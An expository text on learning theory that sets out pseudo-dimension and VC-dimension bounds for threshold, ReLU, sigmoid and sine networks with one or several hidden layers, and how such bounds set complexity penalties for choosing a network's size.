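# Pseudo-dimension bounds for neural networks with several hidden layers and the choice of complexity penalties

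## Choosing a network's size with a complexity penalty

The pseudo-dimension measures how rich a set of real-valued functions is. Learning theorists have bounded how large it can get for a neural network with a given number of weights and layers. These bounds can help with model selection, which here means deciding from a finite sample how large a network to fit. A large network can fit the data more closely than a small one, but some of what it fits is noise. A complexity penalty counters this by adding to each network's error on the sample a term that grows with the network's size, and an upper bound on the pseudo-dimension is one way to set that term.

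A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result through a fixed activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, max(0, x), which has two linear pieces, zero for negative x and x itself for positive x. The units are arranged in layers, and the last unit produces the prediction. The architecture is the set of units and the connections between them, and training sets the weights and biases.

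### Risk, training error and the price of a larger class

The data are n examples, each a pair of an input X and a target Y, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. A loss function with values between 0 and 1 measures how far a prediction f(X) is from Y. The risk of f, written R(f), is its expected loss on a new example from the same distribution. Its training error, R̂(f), is its average loss on the n examples. We want f to have low risk, but we can compute only its training error because the distribution is unknown.

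The functions a network architecture can compute, over all possible values of its weights, form a model class. A sequence of growing networks gives a sequence of classes F₁, F₂, …, and each usually contains the one before it, because a larger network can set its extra weights to zero. When the classes are nested, the lowest training error in the class cannot rise as the network grows, but the risk of the function that attains it can.

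An extreme case shows how far training error can fall below risk. Suppose the input is a real number and the target is a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, independent of the input. We use squared loss and clip predictions to [0, 1] to keep the loss bounded. No function has risk below 1/4, which the constant prediction 1/2 attains. But a network with one hidden layer of n − 1 ReLU units can fit any n points with distinct inputs exactly, so with 100 such examples and 99 hidden units, the training error can be zero while the risk is still at least 1/4.

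Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, describe the conflict by splitting the excess risk in two. Write f̂ₖ for the function with the smallest training error in class Fₖ, and R* for the smallest risk that any function at all can achieve. Then

$$R(\hat f_k) - R^* = \Big[R(\hat f_k) - \inf_{f \in F_k} R(f)\Big] + \Big[\inf_{f \in F_k} R(f) - R^*\Big].$$

The second bracket is the approximation error, which is the excess risk of the best function in the class. It shrinks or stays the same as the class gets larger. The first bracket is the estimation error, which is the additional excess risk from choosing a function using finite data. It tends to grow with the class. In the coin-toss example, the approximation error is zero for every class that contains the constant 1/2, so the excess risk of a large network there is all estimation error. Neither bracket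 can be computed from the sample, because both involve risks.

Structural risk minimization, also known as complexity regularization, gets around this by adding a penalty Cₖ to the training error of each class and choosing the class with the smallest sum:

$$\text{choose } k \text{ to minimize } \hat R(\hat f_k) + C_k.$$

The penalty Cₖ usually comes from an upper bound on the largest gap between risk and training error in class k. If Cₖ is at least as large as that gap in every class, then a function's training error plus Cₖ is at least as large as its risk, so the rule minimizes an upper bound on the risk. Pseudo-dimension bounds help determine Cₖ, which grows with the pseudo-dimension and shrinks as the sample size n grows.

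Anthony and Bartlett (1999), in *Neural Network Learning*, motivate the rule by noting that an ordinary error bound for a network with W weights holds only if W was fixed before anyone saw the data, but one would like to choose W after looking at the data. Most practitioners do this by holding back some examples and comparing the trained networks on those. This works, but it leaves fewer examples for training, as Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi point out. With a penalty, every example can be used for training.

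### Penalties as tolerances

The penalty, also called the tolerance term, is the amount by which the risk of a function in a class may exceed its training error without breaking the guarantee. A rich class needs a larger penalty because some of its many functions will fit the sample well by chance.

With only two classes the rule comes down to one inequality. The larger class wins exactly when

$$\hat R(\hat f_1) - \hat R(\hat f_2) > C_2 - C_1,$$

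that is, when its training error is lower by more than the difference of the two tolerances. Suppose a small network has training error 0.20 and tolerance 0.05, and a larger one has training error 0.16 and tolerance 0.12. The sums are 0.25 and 0.28, so the small network wins although it fits worse. The larger network would have had to bring its training error below 0.13.

The choice depends only on the difference between the two tolerances, so a bound that is too large by the same constant for both networks does not affect it. For example, adding 0.10 to both tolerances raises the upper bound on each network's risk but leaves the choice the same. A bound that is too large by a constant factor can change the choice, because the difference grows by that factor too. Multiplying both tolerances by three gives 0.15 and 0.36, which differ by 0.21. The small network's training error is only 0.20,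 so the larger network can be ruled out before it is trained, since it would lose even if it fit every example perfectly.

The main worry about penalties from worst-case theory is that the bounds behind them may be too conservative for a specific distribution. These bounds are distribution-free, so they must also hold for distributions much less favorable than the one at hand. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi give this as the reason for estimating penalties from the data instead. According to Anthony and Bartlett, the problem occurs when the network size that minimizes the bound differs from the size that minimizes the error, which can happen even though the bound is tight for some other distribution.

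### Counting what a class can do

The richness of a network's class is better measured by counting what its functions do on a finite set of points than by counting the functions themselves, since the weights take infinitely many values. For classifiers, which answer yes or no at each input, m points have 2ᵐ possible labelings. The growth function of a class is the largest number of these labelings that the class can produce on m points, over all choices of the points. A class shatters a set if it produces every labeling of that set. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC-dimension, is the size of the largest set the class shatters, and it is infinite if there is no largest.

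Consider classifiers on the real line that label a point x positive when ax + b > 0. The positive region is a half-line, the whole line, or empty. Two points can be labeled in all four ways, but three points can't be labeled in all eight, because no half-line contains the middle point and excludes both outer ones. The VC-dimension is therefore 2. The growth function is 2m, so ten points can be labeled in only 20 of 1,024 ways. For any class with finite VC-dimension, once m exceeds that dimension, the growth function increases only like a power of m instead of doubling with each new point. This makes it possible to bound the gap between training error and risk for every function in the class at once.

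Regression networks output real numbers, and the pseudo-dimension carries the same count over to them by giving each point its own threshold. A class F of real-valued functions pseudo-shatters the points x₁, …, xₘ if there are thresholds r₁, …, rₘ such that, for every one of the 2ᵐ patterns of "above" and "below", some function f in F has

$$f(x_i) > r_i \text{ exactly at the points marked "above"}.$$

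The thresholds stay fixed while the function varies from pattern to pattern. The pseudo-dimension is the largest m for which this is possible. Baxter (1994), in *Learning Internal Representations*, credits the notion to Pollard's work of 1984 and the name to Haussler in 1992. (Baxter also thought "splatter" a better word than "shatter", since the class spreads its values over every combination of above and below. It did not catch on.)

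Straight lines on the real line are a case one can do by hand. Their pseudo-dimension is 2, and the proof has two halves.

Lines can produce all four patterns of above and below at the points x = 0 and x = 1 with both thresholds at 0. The constant line 1 is above the threshold at both points, and the constant line −1 is below it at both. The line 1 − 2x is above at 0 and below at 1, and 2x − 1 does the reverse. The pseudo-dimension is therefore at least 2.

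For three points x₁ < x₂ < x₃, no choice of thresholds r₁, r₂, r₃ lets straight lines produce all eight patterns of above and below. Since x₂ lies between the other two points, x₂ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₃ for some λ between 0 and 1, and a line's value at x₂ is the same weighted average of its values at x₁ and x₃. Let ρ = λr₁ + (1 − λ)r₃ be the height at x₂ of the line that joins the two outer thresholds. If r₂ ≥ ρ, a line that is below its thresholds at both ends has a value of at most ρ at x₂, so it cannot be above r₂ there, and the pattern below, above, below is missing. If r₂ < ρ, a line that is above its thresholds at both ends has a value greater than ρ at x₂, so it cannot be below r₂ there, and the pattern above, below, above is missing.

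Linear functions of d inputs, with a free constant term, have pseudo-dimension d + 1. More generally, Anthony and Bartlett prove that the pseudo-dimension of any vector space of functions equals its ordinary linear dimension, which is where the word "dimension" comes from. For these classes, the pseudo-dimension is the number of free coefficients. Networks with a hidden layer do not form a vector space, because the sum of two networks with k hidden units each generally needs 2k hidden units. Their pseudo-dimension need not equal the number of weights and is harder to bound.

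According to the same book, applying a fixed non-decreasing function to the output of every function in a class never raises the class's pseudo-dimension. This is useful in regression. Cutting predictions off at 0 and 1, as in the coin-toss example, applies such a function, so it never raises the pseudo-dimension.

### Weights, units and layers

Three numbers describe the size of a network. W is the total number of weights and biases, U is the number of computing units, including the output unit but not the inputs, and L is the number of layers, including the output layer. A network with h hidden layers has L = h + 1. For example, a fully connected network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units each and one output has 220 weights and biases leading into its first hidden layer, 420 into the second and 21 into the output, so W = 661, U = 41 and L = 3.

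Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) use this convention in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*. *Nearly Optimal VC-Dimension and Pseudo-Dimension Bounds for Deep Neural Network Derivatives* (2023) counts only the hidden layers, so the network just described would have L = 2. Anthony and Bartlett's "two-layer network" has a single hidden layer. The difference matters most for shallow networks. With one hidden layer, a bound proportional to the number of layers changes by a factor of two depending on which count is used.

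W must also be defined carefully when connections share weights. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations*, studies networks in which a short list of free numbers generates all the weights through a fixed linear rule, and counts the free numbers separately from the places they fill in the network. In an ordinary network, where every weight varies independently, the two counts are equal.

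### From VC-dimension to pseudo-dimension

Most of the hard theorems about networks concern the VC-dimension of the classifiers obtained by thresholding a network's output at zero. Selecting a regression network requires the pseudo-dimension, but the two are close enough that a bound on one can be used for the other.

The VC-dimension is never larger than the pseudo-dimension. Its definition is the same except that every threshold must be zero, and restricting the thresholds cannot increase the number of points the network can shatter.

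For the other direction, the threshold becomes an input. The pseudo-dimension of a class is exactly the VC-dimension of the classifiers that take a pair (x, r) and output 1 if f(x) > r and 0 otherwise. A slightly larger network can compute these classifiers. Anthony and Bartlett add one input for r and a new output unit that compares f(x) with r, and they conclude that the pseudo-dimension of the original network is at most the VC-dimension of the enlarged one. If the original output unit is linear, the new unit is unnecessary, because r can be fed straight into the original one with weight −1, and the network then computes f(x) − r. As *A general approximation lower bound in $L^p$ norm* (2022) notes, this adds one input and one weight and leaves the depth unchanged, provided that connections may skip layers. The theorems of Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues allow such connections.

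Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues go further and state that the pseudo-dimension and VC-dimension are equal for any fixed architecture, citing Anthony and Bartlett's theorem. The theorem is weaker than that, because the VC-dimension on its right-hand side is that of the enlarged network. A free bias at the output can absorb a threshold shared by all the points, but the pseudo-dimension allows a different threshold at each point, so the bias is not enough to prove equality either.

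A network with a single hidden ReLU unit on the real line shows the difference. It computes functions of the form a·max(0, wx + b) + c, which are constant on one side of a kink and linear on the other. These functions are monotone, so the region where one is positive is a half-line, the whole line or empty, and the VC-dimension is 2, as for straight lines. We now place three points at x = 0, 1 and 2, with thresholds 0, 1 and 2.

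| Function | Values at 0, 1, 2 | Relative to thresholds 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 3, 3 | above, above, above |
| 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | above, above, below |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | above, below, below |
| −1 | −1, −1, −1 | below, below, below |
| 3·max(0, x) − 1 | −1, 2, 5 | below, above, above |
| 3·max(0, x − 1) − 0.5 | −0.5, −0.5, 2.5 | below, below, above |
| 3·max(0, x − 1) + 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 3.5 | above, below, above |
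| −3·max(0, 1 − x) + 1.5 | −1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | below, above, below |

All eight patterns occur, so the pseudo-dimension is at least 3. The sloping thresholds make this possible because f(x) − x can fall and then rise, which f cannot do.

The difference between the VC-dimension and the pseudo-dimension hardly matters for penalties. Any upper bound on the VC-dimension that holds for all architectures of a given size also bounds the pseudo-dimension with W + 1 in place of W, which means using 662 instead of 661 for the 661-weight network. The upper bounds on the two dimensions are of the same order, and any lower bound on the VC-dimension is also a lower bound on the pseudo-dimension.

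## Bounding the pseudo-dimension of a network with one hidden layer

A network with d inputs and one hidden layer of k units computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,\psi(w_j\cdot x + b_j) + c,$$

where ψ is the activation function, wⱼ and bⱼ are the weights and bias of the j-th hidden unit, and the aⱼ and c belong to the output unit. It has W = k(d + 2) + 1 weights and biases and U = k + 1 units.

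How fast the pseudo-dimension grows with W depends on ψ. If ψ(z) = z, the network computes only linear functions of its inputs, so its pseudo-dimension is d + 1 for every k and, as Anthony and Bartlett note, does not increase with the number of parameters. For threshold units and ReLUs, the largest pseudo-dimension that W weights can produce is of order W log W. For sigmoid units, the best general upper bound can grow almost as fast as W⁴, and nobody knows how tight it is. If ψ is the sine, a single hidden unit makes the pseudo-dimension infinite.

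### Threshold units

A threshold unit outputs 1 if its net input, the weighted sum plus the bias, is positive, and 0 otherwise. This case is the easiest because a layer of such units can respond to m inputs in only finitely many ways. A single unit with d inputs has VC-dimension d + 1, which limits it to (em/(d+1))^(d+1) labelings of m points once m is at least d + 1. The k hidden units together have at most the k-th power of that many joint responses. For each joint response, the output unit acts as a threshold unit with k inputs. If we threshold the network's output to get a classifier, its growth function is therefore at most

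$$\Big(\frac{em}{d+1}\Big)^{k(d+1)}\Big(\frac{em}{k+1}\Big)^{k+1} \le \Big(\frac{emU}{W}\Big)^{W}.$$

The right-hand side equals the product when the W parameters are spread evenly over the U units, and an uneven spread makes the product smaller. Shattering m points requires 2ᵐ labelings, which exceeds this bound once m is large enough. Anthony and Bartlett conclude that the VC-dimension is below 2W log₂(2U/ln 2). The same argument works unit by unit at any depth. They credit the result to Cover (1968) and this proof to Baum and Haussler (1989). For the pseudo-dimension of a network with a linear output unit, W + 1 replaces W in the bound.

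The VC-dimension of a network can grow faster than its number of parameters W. *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension* (Maass, 1994) proved this with a network that packs many bits into each weight. Many researchers had conjectured that the true bound was proportional to W, which would have made the logarithm an artifact of the proof. The conjecture was plausible because one threshold unit has a VC-dimension equal to its number of parameters, and it is hard to see how a network could exceed the sum over its units.

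Let N be a power of 2. Each input in Maass's shattered set specifies a row, a column and a bit position, so a labeling of the set is an N × N table of strings of log₂ N bits. Maass rewrites this table as a combination of four tables in which no entry appears twice in the same column. For each column and each possible entry, one weight stores the number of the row containing that entry, an integer from 1 to N. The first hidden layer compares the input's row with these weights to find the entry, and the second selects the specified bit. A network with at most 17N² connections therefore shatters N² log₂ N points.

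Maass's theorem requires at least two hidden layers, although it is often quoted as the matching lower bound for threshold networks in general. Sakurai proved the matching bound for one hidden layer in 1993. As Anthony and Bartlett report it, this bound requires real inputs and a k that is at most exponential in the number of inputs. For binary inputs, their own argument for one hidden layer gives only dk + 1 shattered points, which is at least 3W/5. It places d points on the decision boundary of each hidden unit and shifts the boundary slightly to put any chosen subset on the positive side. If the inputs are binary and the number of connections into each hidden unit is fixed, the dimension grows only linearly in W, with no logarithmic factor.

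The upper and lower bounds match up to a constant factor, but that factor is large. Anthony and Bartlett state Maass's lower bound as (1/132)·W log₂(U/16), while the upper bound has a leading constant of 2. A penalty has to use the constant from the upper bound.

### ReLUs: cutting up the space of weights

A ReLU has infinitely many possible outputs, so we can no longer count the responses of the hidden layer. Instead we hold the data points fixed, treat the weights as the variables, and ask how many regions of weight space behave differently on those points. The tool is a lemma about polynomials:

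*Let p₁, …, pₘ be polynomials of degree at most D in v variables, with v ≤ m. As the variables range over all real values, the polynomials produce at most 2(2emD/v)ᵛ different patterns of signs, where a sign records only whether a polynomial is positive or not.*

The one-variable case shows why such a bound must hold. A nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, so m of them have at most mD roots in total. Signs can change only at a root, and the roots cut the line into at most mD + 1 intervals. With more variables, the polynomials vanish on curves or surfaces, and one counts the connected pieces these cut the space into. For example, twenty straight lines cut the plane into at most 211 regions. The lemma allows them 5,911 sign patterns, well above 211 but far below the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible if the twenty signs were independent. Warren proved the first bound of this form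 in 1968, and Goldberg and Jerrum turned it into a bound on growth functions in 1995. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues use the version above in their proof for networks of any depth. For one hidden layer, their proof takes the following form.

Fix m points x₁, …, xₘ and thresholds r₁, …, rₘ, with m ≥ W. We want to bound the number of patterns the network can produce, where a pattern records whether the output at each xᵢ is above or below rᵢ.

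The hidden layer has W₁ = k(d + 1) weights and biases. There is one net input wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ for each unit and each point, mk in all, and each is a polynomial of degree 1 in those W₁ variables. By the lemma, their signs form at most

$$2\Big(\frac{2emk}{W_1}\Big)^{W_1}$$

patterns. This divides weight space into at most that many regions. Within a region, the sign of every net input is fixed, so each hidden unit is either on at xᵢ, where it passes its net input through unchanged, or off, where it outputs zero.

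Now stay inside one region. The network's output relative to the threshold is

$$f(x_i) - r_i = \sum_{j \text{ on at } x_i} a_j\,(w_j\cdot x_i + b_j) + c - r_i.$$

Within the region, xᵢ and rᵢ are constants and the set of units in the sum is fixed, so the expression is a single polynomial in the weights. Its degree is 2 because it contains products of aⱼ with wⱼ and of aⱼ with bⱼ. Applying the lemma again, to m quadratic polynomials in all W variables, gives at most 2(4em/W)^W patterns of above and below for each region.

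Multiplying the two counts bounds the total. The weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means then merges the two factors into one:

$$4\Big(\frac{2emk}{W_1}\Big)^{W_1}\Big(\frac{4em}{W}\Big)^{W} \le 4\Big(\frac{Am}{S}\Big)^{S}, \qquad S = W_1 + W,\quad A = 2e(k+2).$$

If the network pseudo-shatters the m points, all 2ᵐ patterns occur, so taking logarithms gives

$$m \le 2 + S\log_2\frac{Am}{S}.$$

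The left side grows linearly in m and the right side only logarithmically, so the inequality must fail for large m. To find where, try m* = 2 + S log₂(2A log₂ A). At m* the right side is no larger than the left, as one can check using A ≥ 16, which holds for every k ≥ 1. Beyond m* the left side grows faster. No larger set can be pseudo-shattered, and sets with fewer than W points are below m* anyway. Hence

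$$\mathrm{Pdim} \le 2 + (W_1 + W)\log_2\!\big(4e(k+2)\log_2(2e(k+2))\big).$$

Since W₁ is less than W, this is at most of order W log k, and so of order W log W. The proof works for arbitrary thresholds because each rᵢ only changes the constant term of a polynomial. An activation function with more linear pieces changes the bound little, because p breakpoints give p times as many degree-1 polynomials in the first cut, and p enters only inside the logarithm.

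The hidden-layer weights count twice in W₁ + W, once because they set the on/off states and once because they affect the output within a region. Threshold networks avoid this double counting because their output depends only on the output weights once the states are fixed. The repeated counting continues with more hidden layers, which is why the bound grows with depth.

The order W log W cannot be improved for ReLUs either, since two of them can reproduce a threshold unit. For a large number M, the difference max(0, Mz) − max(0, Mz − 1) is 0 when z ≤ 0 and 1 when z ≥ 1/M. On a finite set of points, the difference matches the threshold unit exactly if M is large enough. Replacing each threshold unit with two ReLUs roughly doubles the number of weights, so Sakurai's lower bound holds for ReLUs with a smaller constant. The upper bound is very loose in small cases. For a single hidden ReLU on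 the real line it gives 44, while the earlier table of eight patterns showed only that the pseudo-dimension is at least 3.

### Sigmoid units

The standard sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth version of the threshold function. For a fixed input, the output of a sigmoid network contains exponentials of the weights, which have no polynomial degree, so the lemma does not apply. Replacing σ by a close polynomial approximation does not solve the problem, even though the degree enters the bound only through a logarithm. Shattering depends on the exact sign of the difference between f(x) and its threshold, and this difference can be too small for an approximation of fixed accuracy to preserve every sign.

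The sign-pattern lemma can still be used if the inputs are integers in a fixed range from −D to D, as pixel intensities are. Substituting t = e⁻ʷ for each hidden-layer weight w turns e⁻ʷˣ into tˣ, a power of t. Each hidden unit's output is then a ratio of polynomials, and clearing the denominators allows the lemma to be applied. Bartlett and Williamson show in *The VC Dimension and Pseudodimension of Two-Layer Neural Networks with Discrete Inputs* that the number of training examples needed for such networks grows no faster than W log(WD).

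For real inputs, the sigmoid needs a different way of counting pieces. Before there was any explicit bound, Macintyre and Sontag had shown in 1993, using model theory, that the VC-dimension is finite. Karpinski and Macintyre, in *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks*, gave the first polynomial bound. Their general theorem concerns the equations one gets by setting a network's local computations, at chosen data points, equal to constants. If no such system of equations has a solution set with more than B connected pieces, the VC-dimension is at most 2 log₂ B plus a term that is nearly linear in W. For polynomials, a classical estimate by Milnor makes log B roughly proportional to W, which recovers Goldberg and Jerrum's result. For exponentials they turn to a theorem of Khovanskii, in which B contains the factor

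$$2^{q(q-1)/2},$$

where q is the number of different exponentials in the system.

The large bound comes from this factor. The weight space has W dimensions, so one has to consider systems of up to W equations, each with its own data point. Each data point adds a new exponential for every unit, so q can reach about WU, and 2 log₂ B is then about (WU)².

Units in later layers apply exponentials to the outputs of other exponentials, which Khovanskii's theorem in this form does not cover. Karpinski and Macintyre introduce extra variables for the net input and output of every unit at every data point, so that each equation contains only a plain exponential. The extra variables do not change the number of connected pieces. Nothing in the argument depends on how the units are arranged, and the bound therefore holds at any depth. Anthony and Bartlett give it with explicit constants for the pseudo-dimension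 of a sigmoid network with a linear output unit:

$$\mathrm{Pdim} \le \big((W+2)U\big)^2 + 11(W+2)U\log_2\!\big(18(W+2)U^2\big).$$

For a network with 10 inputs and 20 hidden units, this bound is about 27 million, while the ReLU bound is about 4,930.

### The gap for sigmoid networks

The best lower bounds for sigmoid networks come from using sigmoid units to approximate simpler ones. Multiplying all of a sigmoid unit's weights and its bias by a large number makes it behave like a threshold unit on any finite set of points, provided that no net input is exactly zero. A sigmoid network therefore shatters every finite set that a threshold network of the same shape shatters, so Sakurai's construction gives a lower bound of order W log W for networks with one hidden layer. A sigmoid unit can also approximate a linear unit near a point where its slope is not zero. Koiran and Sontag combined the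 two approximations to build sigmoid networks with a VC-dimension of order W², but the number of layers in these networks grows with W.

For a network with one hidden layer, the pseudo-dimension lies between order W log W and order (WU)². When the network has few inputs and many hidden units, U is nearly proportional to W, so the upper bound approaches order W⁴. Even for deep networks, where the lower bound is of order W², the two bounds can differ by a factor of order W². Karpinski and Macintyre expected a variant of their method to improve the upper bound.

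Recent work has not narrowed this range. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) lists the same lower and upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer, and a nearly linear bound only for bounded integer inputs. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) derives an upper bound for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer in which the weights are fixed and only the biases are free. This bound helps show how many units certain Boolean functions require, but training usually adjusts the weights too.

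Other 2026 papers still use Karpinski and Macintyre's method, which applies to Pfaffian functions. The derivatives of a Pfaffian function are polynomials in the variables, the function itself and earlier functions in a finite chain. The sigmoid is one example, because σ′ = σ − σ². *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the pseudo-dimension of networks with such activations this way, and *$H^2(\Omega)$ A Priori Error Bounds* (2026) does the same for the VC-dimension of tanh networks.

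Khovanskii's factor also appears in *Tubular Neighbourhoods of Pfaffian Sets and Applications to Neural Networks* (2026), which bounds the volume of the region near a classifier's decision boundary. The bound for general sigmoid networks with h hidden units still contains 2^(h(h−1)/2), but the paper conjectures that a polynomial in the layer widths could replace this factor when the depth and the number of inputs are fixed. A proof would suggest that the factor is larger than necessary for sigmoids. It would not by itself close the gap for the VC-dimension, because bounding the VC-dimension requires counting pieces in the space of weights, where the number of variables grows with the network.

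### Activations with infinite dimension

For some activation functions, the pseudo-dimension is infinite even with one hidden unit. Classifiers on the real line that output 1 when sin(ax) > 0, with a as the only weight, can shatter arbitrarily many of the points 1, 2, 4, 8, …, because the binary digits of a/2π can encode the labels. For example, to label 1, 2 and 4 as positive, negative and positive, we write 0 for each positive label and 1 for each negative one, append a final 1, and read the result as the binary fraction 0.0101, which is 0.3125. With a = 2π × 0.3125, the three sines are those of 112.5°, 225° and 450°, with the signs +, −, +. Doubling x shifts the binary expansion by one place, so a different digit determines the sign at each point. Since a can encode any number of labels, the VC-dimension of these classifiers is infinite, and so is the pseudo-dimension of a network with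 a single hidden sine unit.

Ruling out functions that oscillate visibly does not solve the problem. Anthony and Bartlett consider

$$s(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} + c\,z^3 e^{-z^2}\sin z$$

for a small positive constant c. This function is smooth, tends to 0 on the left and 1 on the right, and is convex below zero and concave above, like the sigmoid itself. When c = 0.05, its graph is hard to tell from the sigmoid's. Yet two hidden units can compute

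$$s(ax) + s(-ax) - 1 = 2c\,(ax)^3 e^{-a^2x^2}\sin(ax),$$

in which the sigmoid parts have canceled. For positive a and x, the sign is that of sin(ax), so the dimension is again infinite. Maass (1997), in *Bounds for the Computational Power and Learning Complexity of Analog Neural Nets*, describes a similar construction by Sontag, a smooth monotone activation with which networks of size 2 can compute every Boolean function of n binary inputs. Their VC-dimension is therefore at least 2ⁿ.

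A penalty proportional to the pseudo-dimension would rule out all these networks whatever the sample size. As Anthony and Bartlett say, it seems unnatural that an arbitrarily small change to the activation should affect a network's statistical behaviour. In their example the labels depend on extremely small outputs. At ax = 30 the factor e^(−a²x²) is e⁻⁹⁰⁰, below the smallest positive number that double-precision arithmetic can represent. Replacing s with a piecewise-constant function within Δ of it makes the VC-dimension of a network with one hidden layer finite and at most of order W log(W/Δ).

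The dimension is also finite if bounds on the weights and inputs keep every net input to the sine within a bounded interval. The construction above violates this condition because its inputs double without limit, even though a stays below 2π. The sine is not Pfaffian on the whole line, but *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample* (2026) notes that its restriction to any bounded interval is. The paper's main theorem guarantees finite sample complexity for a much wider family of networks, those whose functions are definable in an o-minimal structure. In such a structure, every definable subset of the line is a finite union of points and intervals. But knowing that the dimension is finite does not give a number to use in a penalty. Karpinski and Macintyre observe that o-minimality guarantees some bound B on the number of connected pieces, but not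 a good one.

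## Bounding the pseudo-dimension of a network with several hidden layers

Adding hidden layers can raise the pseudo-dimension even when the number of weights stays the same. For ReLU networks with W weights and L layers, the largest possible pseudo-dimension is of order WL log W unless L is nearly as large as W. The same holds for any other activation with a fixed number of linear pieces. For threshold networks, the largest possible pseudo-dimension is of order W log W at every depth. The bounds differ because a ReLU can pass a real number to the next layer, while a threshold unit can pass only a 0 or a 1.

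### Three upper bounds

Goldberg and Jerrum gave the first general bound in 1995. It covers activations made of a fixed number of polynomial pieces of fixed degree, and it is of order W² at any depth. Their method describes the sign of the network's output by a logical formula whose parts are polynomial inequalities in the weights. Take the small network

$$f(x) = a_1\max(0, w_1x) + a_2\max(0, w_2x).$$

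The signs of w₁x and w₂x determine which hidden units are on. If both are on, f(x) is positive when a₁w₁x + a₂w₂x > 0. If only one is on, f(x) is positive when that unit's term is positive, and if neither is on, f(x) is zero. Five inequalities therefore determine whether f(x) is positive. Goldberg and Jerrum proved that if s inequalities of degree at most D are enough to determine this for every input, the VC-dimension is at most 2W log₂(8eDs).

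Every on/off pattern of the units leads to a different polynomial, so the number of inequalities grows exponentially with the number of units. However, the bound depends only on the logarithm of this number. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues count fewer than 2·3^U inequalities for a ReLU network with U units, so the bound is of order WU. This is never worse than W², since every unit has at least one weight. For fully connected ReLU networks, a lemma in Zhang's 2026 paper on generated weights implies a pseudo-dimension of at most 8WU.

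Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir improved on W² in 1998 by using the arrangement of the units in layers. Their bound is of order WL log W + WL². *Neural Network Learning* contains a version with all its constants, which *Learnability of Competitive Threshold Models* (2022) quotes. For activations with p breakpoints and pieces of degree at most D, it is

$$\mathrm{VCdim} \le 2WL\log_2\!\Big(\frac{4WUL(p+1)}{\ln 2}\Big) + 2WL^2\log_2(D+1) + 2L.$$

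For ReLUs, D = 1 and the middle term is 2WL². Such a term comes from allowing the degree of the polynomials to double at every layer. With ReLUs, the degree grows by only one per layer. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues used this in the full version of their paper, published in 2019, to remove the L² term for all piecewise-linear activations.

### The explicit bound and effective depth

Write kᵢ for the number of units in layer i, and Wᵢ for the number of weights and biases in layers 1 to i together. For a ReLU network with more than two units, the bound of Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues is

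$$\mathrm{Pdim} \le L + \bar L\,W\log_2\!\big(4eR\log_2(2eR)\big), \qquad \bar L = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{L}W_i, \qquad R = \sum_{i=1}^{L} i\,k_i.$$

With one hidden layer, this bound is the one derived in the previous section. It is stated for the VC-dimension, but the proof also covers the pseudo-dimension, as it does for one hidden layer. If the activation has p breakpoints, pR replaces R.

The effective depth L̄ is the average number of times a weight is counted in the sum W₁ + W₂ + … + W_L. A weight in layer 1 is included in every term, so it counts L times. A weight in layer 2 counts L − 1 times, and a weight into the output unit counts once. The effective depth is near 1 if almost all the weights lead into the output unit, (L + 1)/2 if every layer has the same number of weights, and near L if almost all the weights are in the first layer. In the 661-weight network with two hidden layers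 of 20 units, the layers have 220, 420 and 21 weights, so the effective depth is (3 × 220 + 2 × 420 + 21)/661, or about 2.3.

Two networks can have the same W, U and L but quite different bounds. Suppose both have one input, the first has hidden layers of 40, 40, 5 and 5 units, and the second has the same layers in reverse order.

| Hidden layers | Weights in layers 1 to 5 | W | Effective depth |
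|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 5, 5 | 80, 1,640, 205, 30, 6 | 1,961 | 3.90 |
| 5, 5, 40, 40 | 10, 30, 240, 1,640, 41 | 1,961 | 2.15 |

The logarithm is slightly larger for the second network, since R gives more weight to units in late layers, but the bound for the first is still about 1.7 times as large. A penalty based on W and L alone would be the same for both.

### The proof, layer by layer

The proof extends the argument for one hidden layer. It divides the space of weights into regions, one layer at a time, until every unit's on/off state at each of the m data points is the same throughout a region.

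A very narrow network shows all the steps. It has one input and two hidden layers of one unit each:

$$f(x) = a_3\max\big(0,\; a_2\max(0,\; a_1x + b_1) + b_2\big) + b_3.$$

Here W = 6 and L = 3.

In the first round, the net input of the first unit is a₁x + b₁. At the m data points this gives m polynomials of degree 1 in the two variables a₁ and b₁. By the sign-pattern lemma they have at most 2(em)² sign patterns, so we cut weight space into at most that many regions. Within each region, the first unit is on at a fixed set of data points.

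In the second round, we stay inside one of these regions. At a point where the first unit is on, the net input of the second unit is

$$a_2(a_1x + b_1) + b_2,$$

and where the first unit is off, it is just b₂. Either way it is one fixed polynomial, now of degree 2 and in four variables. The lemma allows at most 2(em)⁴ sign patterns, so we cut each region into at most that many smaller ones.

In the last round, both units' states are fixed at every data point. Where both are on, the output is

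$$a_3a_2a_1x + a_3a_2b_1 + a_3b_2 + b_3,$$

which has degree 3 in six variables. Comparing it with the thresholds gives at most 2(em)⁶ patterns of above and below in each of the smaller regions.

Multiplying the three counts gives at most 8(em)¹² patterns. Shattering m points requires 2ᵐ patterns. Since 2ᵐ > 8(em)¹² for every m ≥ 101, the pseudo-dimension is at most 100.

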